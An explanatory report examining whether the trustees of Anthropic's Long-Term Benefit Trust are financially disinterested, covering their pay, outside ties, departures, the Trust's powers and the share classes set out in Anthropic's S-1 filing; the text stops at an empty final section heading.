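# Anthropic's promise that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no financial stake

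## What Anthropic promised about its trustees' money

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops the Claude AI models and went public in November 2026. A small outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The Trust has up to five voting members, called trustees, who serve one-year terms. They do not sit on Anthropic's board or manage the company.

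When Anthropic presented the Trust to the public in September 2023, it described the trustees, who choose most of the company's board, as "financially disinterested", meaning roughly that they neither gain nor lose money with the company's fortunes. The sums involved have grown a good deal since then. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and press reports before the listing mentioned a figure above $2 trillion.

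### Why the company wanted electors without a stake

A corporation's board of directors picks the chief executive, oversees senior management, and answers to the stockholders. In its post of September 19, 2023, Anthropic listed the ways stockholders hold directors accountable. Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for failing in their legal duties. Companies also often pay directors in stock, which ties the directors' own wealth to the share price. A director may be free to consider the interests of the general public, but all of these pressures favor the stockholders.

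Anthropic argued that this matters more for an AI company than for most because it expected AI to produce unusually large externalities, both good and bad, before laws and social norms had caught up. An externality is a cost or benefit that a deal between two parties imposes on a third party who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the public has no contract with it and so nothing to bargain with. Anthropic did not think that profit and public benefit conflict most of the time, and it did not expect the Trust to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. It worried about rare occasions with very high stakes, for example when carefully testing a new model for catastrophic risks would prevent the company from being first to market.

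Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. The form protects directors when they put safety ahead of profit, but Anthropic judged it insufficient because it gives the public no vote and no right to sue.

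The company therefore added Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which carries the right to elect certain directors (the Class T directors). Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023) that the Trust would elect one director out of five at first, then two, then three. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for Class T directors. The Trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees run to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. Its aim is the same as the company's.

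Anthropic called the result "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no financial interest in the company. The trustees' own finances matter because if a trustee owned a block of ordinary shares, most of the board would again answer to somebody with a personal interest in the share price, which is the situation Anthropic set out to change.

### The words of September 2023

The post opens by describing the Trust as "an independent body of five financially disinterested members". Anthropic stated this as fact, but did not define "financially disinterested" or present it as a rule that would bind later trustees.

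Later in the post, Anthropic described the Trust's setup as "designed to insulate" trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they would be independent enough to weigh the public's interests as well as those of stockholders. "Designed to insulate" suggests a specific mechanism, but the post does not describe one. It mentions no ban on owning shares, no duty to disclose or sell holdings, and nobody responsible for checking. The trustees' task is to see that Anthropic balances investors' returns against other interests, not to oppose the investors, so Anthropic promised trustees closer to neutral referees than to advocates for the public.

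Anthropic also promised that the trustees would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. This makes the financial promise harder to keep. It would be easy to find five people with no connection to AI companies if they didn't need to know about AI, but people who know the field well have often worked with those companies or their funders.

The lawyers' account gives more detail on how the Trust works, but it doesn't say what trustees may own or what they earn. Morley and colleagues describe how sitting trustees choose new ones, how trustees can request information from the company, and how certain stockholders can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. Most of this concerns the trustees' relationship with management and stockholders. The only passage on money is an endnote about the value of the Class T stock.

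Rules of that kind would normally be in the trust agreement, the contract that sets the Trust's internal rules. Anthropic kept the agreement private for about three years, so outsiders could not check the company's description of the trustees against it. An early critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, could list only three public sources on the Trust, all from 2023: Anthropic's post, the lawyers' post and an article in Vox. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement was still not public on October 7, 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, made the same point two weeks later.

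"Financially disinterested" could mean that trustees own no shares in the company, receive no pay from it, have no other ties to it or its investors, or will not take a job there afterwards. Anthropic's descriptions clearly cover share ownership. They do not rule out pay, address other ties only in general terms, and do not mention later employment.

### Shares and profits

The 2023 post does not mention trustees' shareholdings, but a trustee who held stock would not be "financially disinterested" in any ordinary sense. Anthropic was more explicit later, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust. It wrote that new trustees "have no financial stake in Anthropic". Its fullest statement came in July 2026, when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee. Anthropic said then that trustees hold no equity in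 the company, do not share in its profits, and are paid "only for their time and service".

The July wording, "no equity in Anthropic", is clearer than anything before it but slightly narrower. "No financial stake" would seem to rule out a loan to the company or money in a venture fund that had invested in it. "No equity" might not, because a loan isn't equity and the fund, not the trustee, would own the shares. This comparison doesn't imply that any trustee has such a holding. After the stock market listing, a trustee with ordinary retirement savings may also acquire a small indirect stake without choosing to, because broad index funds tend to buy shares of large listed companies. Government conflict-of-interest rules commonly exempt diversified funds for this reason. Anthropic's short descriptions don't go into such detail.

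Anthropic next stated the promise in its S-1, the registration statement that a company must file with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026. The cover page of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as one that "is intended to operate as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". It lists the same four fields of expertise as the 2023 version, but it omits the number five (the Trust had four members at the time) and replaces "is" with "is intended to operate as".

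One can read this as a weaker promise. If a trustee bought shares, the 2023 sentence would become false, but the S-1 sentence would stay true as long as Anthropic's intention was sincere. A stockholder who relies on the S-1 sentence has Anthropic's word about its aim but no assurance about the outcome. Three months earlier, Anthropic had told the public without hedging that trustees hold no equity, so it could evidently state the fact when it wanted to.

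One can also read it as the usual caution of a securities filing. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement, and a company's lawyers draft with that in mind. Anthropic does not control its trustees' private finances and cannot vouch for what they will own next year. The rest of the cover page fits this explanation. Its wording is definite where the law or the company's charter settles a matter: Anthropic is "required to balance" the various interests, and Class T stock "has no economic rights". It is tentative where the facts depend on how people behave. The earlier phrase "designed to insulate" also described an intention rather than a result, so such language was not new in 2026.

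Legal caution is probably the better explanation for the change in wording. Still, of all these descriptions, the one in the S-1 commits Anthropic to the least, even though it is the one investors could most easily sue over.

The trustees do hold one kind of Anthropic stock, Class T, on the Trust's behalf. In 2023 Morley and colleagues called the financial claim attached to it "very small", because the shares were few and their economic rights limited. The S-1, by contrast, states that the stock has "no economic rights". Anthropic may have removed the remaining claim when it revised its charter in September 2026. According to loops, a reverse split then turned the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, but a reverse split only reduces the number of shares, so it would not by itself explain the loss of economic rights.

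The difference hardly affects the trustees' personal finances. They are not beneficiaries of the Trust, so any money from the stock would have had to serve the Trust's purpose. The same applies to a more remote possibility that loops found in the September charter, which allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock if the Trust and large majorities of other stockholders agreed. The Trust would own the converted stock, not the trustees personally.

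### Pay

In the September 2023 post, Anthropic did not say whether trustees were paid. In the July 2026 statement, it confirmed that they are but did not give an amount.

By August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) had reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, an article for the technology news site The Information, that trustees earn "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" and get no shares. This rests on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and the pay could be anything from $200,000 to $900,000 or more. The same person said that trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. The cover page of the S-1 does not cover pay.

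A trustee paid several hundred thousand dollars a year is still disinterested in the sense that mattered to Anthropic's argument. A fixed fee does not rise with the share price, so it gives a trustee no reason to prefer a profitable launch to a cautious delay. The word "only" in the July statement would exclude stock options or a bonus tied to the company's results. A paid trustee does have an interest in Anthropic's survival, since the fees would stop if the company went bankrupt, but that interest is much weaker than an interest in its growth.

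The fee does give trustees an interest in keeping their posts. Terms last one year, and a trustee who wants another needs the support of the other trustees. Management has no vote, which is an important protection, but Morley and colleagues explain that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Management might then object to reappointing a trustee who had just helped remove a director it liked. The fee may matter little to a trustee with a large salary elsewhere, but it could be a substantial part of another trustee's income, and calling that trustee "financially disinterested" would be somewhat generous.

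This doesn't mean trustees should work for free. Unpaid trustees would probably have less time for the job, and only people with other income could afford to take it. But an outsider would need to know the amount and terms of the fee to judge the arrangement, and a range from an anonymous source is a poor substitute for those details.

### The directors whom the trustees elect

Anthropic's promise covers the trustees but not the directors, who have more direct power over the company. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to very powerful AI, while the trustees chose much of the board and offered advice.

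This leaves a gap in Anthropic's original argument, which named election and removal, lawsuits, and payment in stock as the things that tie directors to stockholders' financial interests. Class T stock changes who elects and removes a majority of the directors, but stockholders can still sue, and Anthropic did not promise in the post to avoid paying directors in stock. Its remark that directors often receive shares was about corporations in general, so it does not show how Anthropic pays its own board. A Class T director could own Anthropic shares without contradicting anything the company has promised about its trustees.

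Some other directors certainly have large holdings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board but is not a Class T director. Weinberg and Pau estimate that he owns roughly 2% of the company, worth about $19 billion at the May 2026 valuation. Nobody would expect a founder to be disinterested, and Anthropic never suggested it. A Class T director with a much smaller but still valuable block of shares is a harder case, because disinterested trustees elected that director to keep financial interest in check. Anthropic could fairly reply that such a director still has to consider the risk of removal by the Trust, and that this is the accountability it set out to create. But the director would still be weighing the loss of a board seat against a personal gain from a higher share price.

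### Other ties, and jobs afterwards

In the July 2026 statement, Anthropic described trustees as independent of "the company's management and investors", then gave the facts about equity, profits and pay, apparently to explain what that meant. Weinberg and Pau likewise describe the Trust as a group of advisers who are neither employees nor investors. So a trustee presumably cannot work for Anthropic or be one of its investors while serving, but neither description clearly rules out looser connections.

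The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If Anthropic or one of its investors gave money to an organization that a trustee leads, the trustee would still hold no equity and take no share of the profits. Anthropic's specific statements would all remain true, but few people would call that trustee wholly disinterested. This case is hypothetical, but it became easier to imagine in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Kahn reported that the fund will donate to philanthropic organizations. A charity hoping for a grant from it would have some interest in the value of those shares.

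Future employment is even further from what the wording covers. All of Anthropic's descriptions are in the present tense and concern serving trustees, and none mentions a waiting period before a former trustee may join the company. Public bodies often impose such a period on departing officials, because someone who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please its management well before it pays them anything. Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, and nothing in the company's published descriptions of its trustees ruled this out.

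## Who has served as a trustee, and why they left

Nine people have served as trustees since Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, and five have left. Cuéllar is the only one who left to work for Anthropic.

### How trustees get their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. The company wrote in its September 2023 post, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the board had searched and interviewed for a year, looking for people with "thoughtfulness, strong character", and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. The company had planned such a body since 2021, when it wrote an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first big investment round.

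Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones. Morley and colleagues compare this to the way directors of a nonprofit hospital pick their successors. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first, but they don't need their agreement. A candidate may get to know management quite well before joining. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee in 2025, he mentioned his conversations with "Dario, Daniela, and the LTBT team" in a statement that Anthropic published. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and his sister Daniela is its president, so Fontaine had talked with two of the people whose work the board oversees. Such meetings are normal before a board appointment, and a sensible candidate would want them, but they also give management a chance to discourage a candidate it dislikes without a veto.

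Anthropic's direct influence over who serves as a trustee has declined. Of the four trustees serving after October 2026, the company's board had chosen only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah. Trustees elected the other three, though the board had chosen all of the first electors. In October 2026, loops cautioned that the trust agreement might also contain selection rules that outsiders didn't know about.

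### What one-year terms do

One reason for the short terms, Morley and colleagues write, is that they ensure trustees "are frequently reevaluated by their peers". If a trustee stops turning up, or takes on outside work that clashes with the role, the others can let the term run out without having to prove misconduct. Only the other trustees judge whether a trustee has done well, and neither the public nor the ordinary stockholders get a vote.

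Short terms are a drawback for trustees' independence. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve terms of up to 14 years so that they can make unpopular decisions without worrying about reappointment. Trustees of Anthropic's Trust face that worry every year, and more so when the Trust is small, since with three trustees each one's renewal depends on two colleagues.

The record so far does not suggest that trustees lose their seats easily. Terms last one year, and Shah has served for more than three years, while Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson each served for more than two, so all three must have had their terms renewed. But such short terms make departures hard to interpret. When Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that they had "concluded their terms", which could mean either that they wanted to move on or that their colleagues preferred someone else. Both praised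 Anthropic's leadership as they left, and there is no public sign of a dispute.

### The nine trustees

The table gives each trustee's main post on joining. The dates for the first five are those of Anthropic's public announcement.

| Trustee | Post on joining | Main field | Joined | Left | Stated reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | CEO, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Global health | September 2023 | Still serving | – |
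| Kanika Bahl | CEO and president, Evidence Action | International development | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | Interim CEO, Effective Ventures US | Charity management | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Jason Matheny | CEO, RAND Corporation | National security and public policy | September 2023 | December 2023 | To avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
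| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | AI safety | September 2023 | April 2024 | To become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Richard Fontaine | CEO, Center for a New American Security | National security | 2025 | Still serving | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Law and public policy | January 2026 | August 2026 | To become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer |
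| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | Economics | July 2026 | Still serving | – |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard University | Physics | October 2026 | Still serving | – |

In 2023 Anthropic described a body of five trustees, but the Trust has rarely had that many. The number fell to four when Matheny left and to three when Christiano left, then rose to four when Fontaine joined. In January 2026 Cuéllar joined and two other trustees left, leaving three. Bernanke joined in July, making four. Cuéllar left in August, leaving three, and Stubbs joined in October, making four.

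The Trust has not had five members since December 2023, except perhaps briefly in January 2026, if Cuéllar joined before Bahl and Robinson left. Anthropic announced all three changes together and described the two departures as already complete.

After Bernanke joined, Anthropic said it would add one more trustee to fill the fifth seat, 杨 reported in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Cuéllar left less than four weeks later, so there were two seats to fill. Stubbs took one of them on October 21, and Kahn counted one remaining vacancy. Anthropic's list of its own news, *Announcements*, shows no further appointment between the filing of the S-1 in late October and November 10, when the company began presenting the share sale to investors.

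The Trust had only three trustees from August 4 to October 21, while Anthropic was revising its charter and preparing to go public. If the trustees vote by simple majority, two of them could have decided any question before the Trust.

### The first two departures

A comment under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces the explanation from Anthropic's company page of why two trustees left. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with policy work at RAND, a research organization that advises the US government. Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate advanced AI models.

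Neither explanation mentions money. RAND's advice on AI would be less credible if its chief executive also helped choose an AI company's board, even if he owned no shares in the company. A government official who evaluates AI models could hardly elect the directors of a company that makes them. In both cases the seat on the Trust threatened the trustee's independence in another job. Anthropic's promise deals with the opposite danger, that an outside interest will affect how a trustee behaves on the Trust.

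Other trustees have led policy institutes while serving. Fontaine runs a think tank that works on national security policy, and Cuéllar ran the Carnegie Endowment, which studies international affairs, for most of his time as a trustee. Matheny's decision therefore looks more like a personal judgment than the result of a general rule that heads of policy institutes cannot serve.

### The four promised fields

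The founding trustees covered all four promised fields (AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise), though unevenly. Bahl and Shah ran charities working on health and poverty in poor countries. Robinson ran an umbrella organization for projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Matheny covered national security and public policy. Christiano, whose research center studies how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend, was the only professional AI safety researcher.

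After Christiano left, the three remaining trustees all ran charities. Robinson was probably familiar with AI risk, since effective altruists have long taken an interest in it. But nobody on the Trust worked mainly in AI safety, national security or government policy until Fontaine joined. He had served on the National Security Council and in the State Department.

Cuéllar's background was closer to AI safety than that of any other trustee since Christiano. He had helped lead a California working group on the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. According to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026), a study Cuéllar co-led informed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to report on their safety standards and on incidents.

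The two newest trustees, Bernanke and Stubbs, have less closely related backgrounds. Bernanke won a Nobel Prize for work on banks and financial crises, and Anthropic wants his help in understanding how AI affects jobs and the economy. Stubbs is best known for helping discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology, which gives him some connection to national security. Kahn reports that Stubbs has written about how AI models can give different answers to the same question, making research results hard to reproduce. That work concerns the reliability of AI, which is fairly far from the catastrophic risks Anthropic had in mind when it set up the Trust.

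Anthropic's own summary reflected the change in July 2026, when it described the trustees' collective experience as covering "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics" and left out AI safety. Three months later, in the S-1, Anthropic again listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields. Judging by their careers, AI safety is the least accurate part of that description.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, meant this partly as a complaint. Anthropic defended the broader mix of backgrounds when it announced Fontaine and Cuéllar, arguing that AI will affect global health and international security as well as technology and business. The trustees' main power is to choose directors, and a former central banker may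 be a better judge of directors than most AI researchers.

But Anthropic's own example in 2023 was testing for catastrophic risks, and without a specialist among them, the trustees would find it harder to judge whether such tests were any good or to know what information to request from the company. One seat was vacant, and appointing an AI safety researcher to it would largely fix this.

Filling it may be difficult because of the other half of the promise. The trustees whose outside work came closest to AI policy or AI safety were arguably Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar, and each of them left within eight months. Matheny left to protect his employer's policy work, Christiano joined the government and Cuéllar joined Anthropic. Three cases don't prove much, but they fit the worry that people who know AI well are in demand from organizations whose interests conflict with serving on the Trust.

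### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar became a trustee on January 21, 2026. He had already announced that he would leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research center and a scholarship program. On July 9, when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it still listed Cuéllar as a trustee. On August 4, when he had been on the Trust for about six and a half months, Anthropic announced his new job, which put him in charge of policy and relations with governments around the world. Dastin reports that Cuéllar answers to Daniela Amodei.

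In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that Cuéllar "has stepped down from the Trust to join the company" and that the Trust would choose a successor "under its normal process". It did not mention conflicts of interest, or say when he and the company began discussing the job or whether he recused himself from any of the Trust's decisions after that. The timing matters because there were only three trustees for most of his term, so each vote carried a lot of weight. The Trust elected Bernanke during those months, for example, though nobody has suggested that this choice was improper.

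Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether Cuéllar would receive shares. Technology companies usually pay senior executives partly in stock, so he probably received some. Under the plan in the S-1, employees other than the founders also receive Class E stock, which carries votes on a few matters but has no economic value, so that stock alone would not give him a financial stake.

Anthropic named him to the job 26 days after it had last described him as a trustee, so any waiting period must have been short unless the company delayed his start. It mentioned no such delay.

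The case against the move is that the prospect of a job is itself a financial interest. A senior post at one of the world's most valuable companies is probably worth far more than a trustee's fee, especially if it comes with shares. For the same reason, US law generally bars federal officials from working on a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job, even if they own none of its stock. By that standard, a trustee would stop being financially disinterested as soon as job talks began.

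Anthropic says Cuéllar held no stake while he served, and he gave up the seat to take the job. His plans to return to Stanford suggest that he didn't join the Trust as a route into the company. There is no public evidence that he took part in a decision while discussing the job, or that he favored management in any decision. A strict ban on later employment would also have a drawback, since the people best suited to be trustees are often people AI companies want to hire.

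The reply defends Cuéllar convincingly, but it is weaker as a defense of the arrangement. A structure meant to insulate trustees from financial interest should not have to rely on their good character, and every trustee now knows that a seat on the Trust can lead directly to a top job at the company. Anthropic could easily address much of this by requiring trustees to tell their colleagues as soon as job talks begin and to stay out of decisions from then on, or by making them wait a year before joining the company. If the Trust already has such a rule, Anthropic had an obvious chance to mention it in August and did not.

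### Other outside ties

Stubbs had dealt with Anthropic as a customer before he joined the Trust. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and helped obtain access to several leading AI models, including Claude, for its members. The faculty's dean announced on October 1 that Stubbs was leaving that role, 20 days before Anthropic announced his appointment. Stubbs's successor as adviser, Douglas Finkbeiner, had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Stubbs declined to comment and referred questions to Anthropic.

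The Crimson does not report that Stubbs gained anything personally from Harvard's use of Claude. Giving up the adviser's role removed the clearest conflict, since he would otherwise have been advising Harvard on whether to use products from a company whose directors he helps elect. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, where the same question could come up on a smaller scale. That would mainly be a matter for Harvard, and the committee seat does not give him a stake in Anthropic.

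Cuéllar has sat on the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, since 2019. When he became a trustee, he was also chairing the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a large grant-making charity. Anthropic mentioned the Hewlett post when it announced his appointment to the trust.

Anthropic said that Bernanke would contribute to its economic research and to "other areas of Anthropic's work". Advising the company is part of a trustee's role and, according to Anthropic, gives him no share in its profits. But it could make him less detached when he judges research he has helped to shape.

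When Anthropic announced Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke as trustees, it named the institutions they worked for but did not say whether the company, its investors or its staff had donated to any of those institutions. A short statement about donations with each appointment would let outsiders check this without searching the donor lists of every think tank and charity involved.

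## What the Trust can do, and who can overrule it

A trustee who owns no shares and has no outside ties may still lack independence if shareholders can change or abolish the Trust. Suppose the trustees wanted the board to delay a very profitable model, and a few large investors could vote to dissolve the Trust the following week. The trustees would have no money at stake, but they might give way to preserve the Trust for a more important dispute. The investors wouldn't have to hold the vote, as long as the trustees knew they could win it.

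### The trustees' formal powers

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove the four Class T directors. According to Anthropic's S-1, Class T stock carries no vote on matters put to stockholders generally, so the trustees cannot vote on ordinary stockholder resolutions.

The Trust has a majority on the board only if it fills all four of its seats. In early October 2026, loops found that one was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three Class T directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. So for more than four months, Dario Amodei could have decided most votes that split evenly between the two groups. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

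Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. Morley and colleagues describe these as board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. The charter's examples, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares.

The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but either could hinder a serious inquiry, because evidence that people are misusing a model is often in customers' conversations, and thorough safety tests can be expensive.

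The Trust may face other limits. The charter refers to a "Voting Agreement" that the Trust appears to have signed, as loops noticed. Anthropic had not published the agreement, which could oblige the trustees to choose directors in certain ways.

### Whether the Trust can block decisions

The Trust can also block company decisions, as The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026, but only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees any authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. Neither Anthropic's 2023 post nor its lawyers' account mentions a veto over business decisions.

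The trustees could still stop a deal by working through the board. After receiving notice of it, they could urge the Class T directors to vote against it and replace any who refused. Four votes out of seven would then defeat the deal. loops presumes that this is the point of the notice requirement. But directors have their own legal duties and can't simply take orders from the trustees. Finding a new director can also take months, as the empty seat shows, and the deal may close before then.

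The trustees can directly veto some changes to the Trust, such as converting its Class T stock into ordinary shares. Whether this protects the Trust depends on how else it can be changed.

### Three ways to change the Trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make an important change to the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on it. The trustees and the board could agree on it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also use the failsafe amendment to make the change without the trustees' consent.

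The time limit on changes agreed with the board makes sense. Once the trustees elect most of the directors, the board's consent would be a weak check, because the trustees could choose people who would approve whatever changes they wanted. The Trust now has the right to elect four of the seven directors, so changes can no longer be made this way.

The lawyers wrote that the failsafe amendment protects stockholders against the actions of the trustees, and that the required supermajority would grow as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. The amendment is a reasonable precaution for what they called "a kind of modest experiment". Trustees choose their own successors, so without some override, a Trust that went badly wrong could stay that way for decades. But the override also gives stockholders power over the trustees, who are supposed to balance stockholders'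 financial interests against the public's.

### Who can enforce the agreement in court

The Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees broke the rules. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement instead gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company for long enough. The required holding period presumably keeps out investors who buy shares just to sue.

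Suing to enforce the agreement is different from changing it. A court would ask whether the trustees had followed the agreement, so the right to sue gives investors little power over trustees who have done so. But the rules leave some room for argument, because the trustees must weigh profit as well as the mission, and an investor could claim that they had neglected profit. Members of the public might want to claim that the trustees had neglected the mission, but they fall into neither of the lawyers' two categories.

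### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, made the case against the Trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic and its lawyers had said only that the failsafe amendment needed a "supermajority", which could mean 60% of the votes or 95%. He noted that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough of the company to reach the threshold easily. He also suspected that the details would look bad, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, though releasing a few percentages would have done it little harm.

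He concluded that the Trust might be quite subordinate to the stockholders, whose power to overrule it could restrain it even if they never used that power. He didn't claim to have proved this, and he accepted that somebody should perhaps have power over the Trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate.

Outside accounts put the threshold at 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that. The 75% figure is broadly right but incomplete. An automated check in May 2026 by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, found that 75% was one of two alternative routes. The other involved majorities of the founders' stock and of the preferred stock, which early investors usually hold. There is less evidence for the 85% figure, though it fits the lawyers' statement that the threshold would rise.

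The worry about Amazon and Google has mostly not held up. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said in 2024 that neither company owned voting shares, so neither would count toward the supermajority. The Longterm Wiki also found that the 75% threshold excluded non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares. After learning more about the rules, Stein-Perlman himself tentatively called the threshold reasonable.

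Leaving out the non-voting shares has a drawback, because it shrinks the group that has to agree. If a third of a company's shares have no vote, the owners of 75% of the rest hold only half of the company. So the threshold was somewhat less demanding than it sounds, even though it excluded the two investors Stein-Perlman had named.

His complaint about secrecy lasted longer. The September 2026 charter, which loops reviewed, had no provision that let stockholders override the Trust. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on charter changes that would harm its rights, so stockholders could not easily add an override against the Trust's wishes. If an override existed, loops reasoned, it had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

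The lack of an override in the charter is a little surprising, because Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the charter and the trust agreement used the same amendment process. Anthropic may have removed that process from the charter later. Even without it, a supermajority of stockholders might be able to get around the Trust, for example by using the trust agreement to change who picks the trustees. The new trustees could then give whatever consent the charter required.

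### The share classes in the S-1

Anthropic's plan for going public, set out in the S-1, shifts the balance of votes a good deal. It provides for five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
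| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The Founder LLC belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. It decides by majority, so any four of them can control its vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Selling more shares to the public does not dilute the 50.1%. The 50.1% applies to elections for the three board seats that the Trust does not fill, so the founders can decide those as well.

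Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google are among the holders of Class N stock. If they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, it becomes Class A stock and gains a vote, but this only divides the 49.9% among more shares. Amazon has also agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

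Large partners can pressure Anthropic even without votes. Rijo also found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. If a cautious delay threatened that money, the board would notice, and the trustees might too. But Google could not use the funding agreement to remove a trustee or abolish the Trust.

### Whether investors can still overrule the Trust

Suppose the threshold for a failsafe amendment is 85% and the Founder LLC's votes count toward it. If stockholders have 1,000 votes in all, 501 held by the Founder LLC and 499 by Class A holders, abolishing the Trust takes 850 votes. If every Class A holder voted for abolition and the Founder LLC voted against it, the proposal would fall 351 votes short. At the old 75% threshold, it would still fall 251 short.

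The founders also own Class A shares, which makes their position stronger. Lichtenberg puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion for all seven. He reports that the Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The founders therefore own about 10% of Anthropic and at least that proportion of the Class A stock, which would give them 50 or more of the 499 Class A votes. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

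By the same arithmetic, the founders can block a failsafe amendment alone but can't pass one. With about 550 votes, they would need another 300 of the remaining 450, or two thirds of them, to reach 85%.

The founders might not be able to veto a failsafe amendment. The S-1 gives the Founder LLC 50.1% of the vote on matters "submitted to stockholders generally", but a failsafe amendment might have its own rules about whose votes count. If Class F votes did not count, the founders would need more than 15% of the Class A votes to block an amendment with ordinary shares, and might have to rely on employees or other friendly holders to reach that threshold.

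If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. If 85% of Class A votes favored abolishing the Trust, 85% of the Class F votes would too, and the investors would win. This is unlikely, because the Founder LLC has seven members, so a yes-or-no vote would lack a majority only if a member abstained or a seat were empty.

### How founders and employees can overrule the Trust

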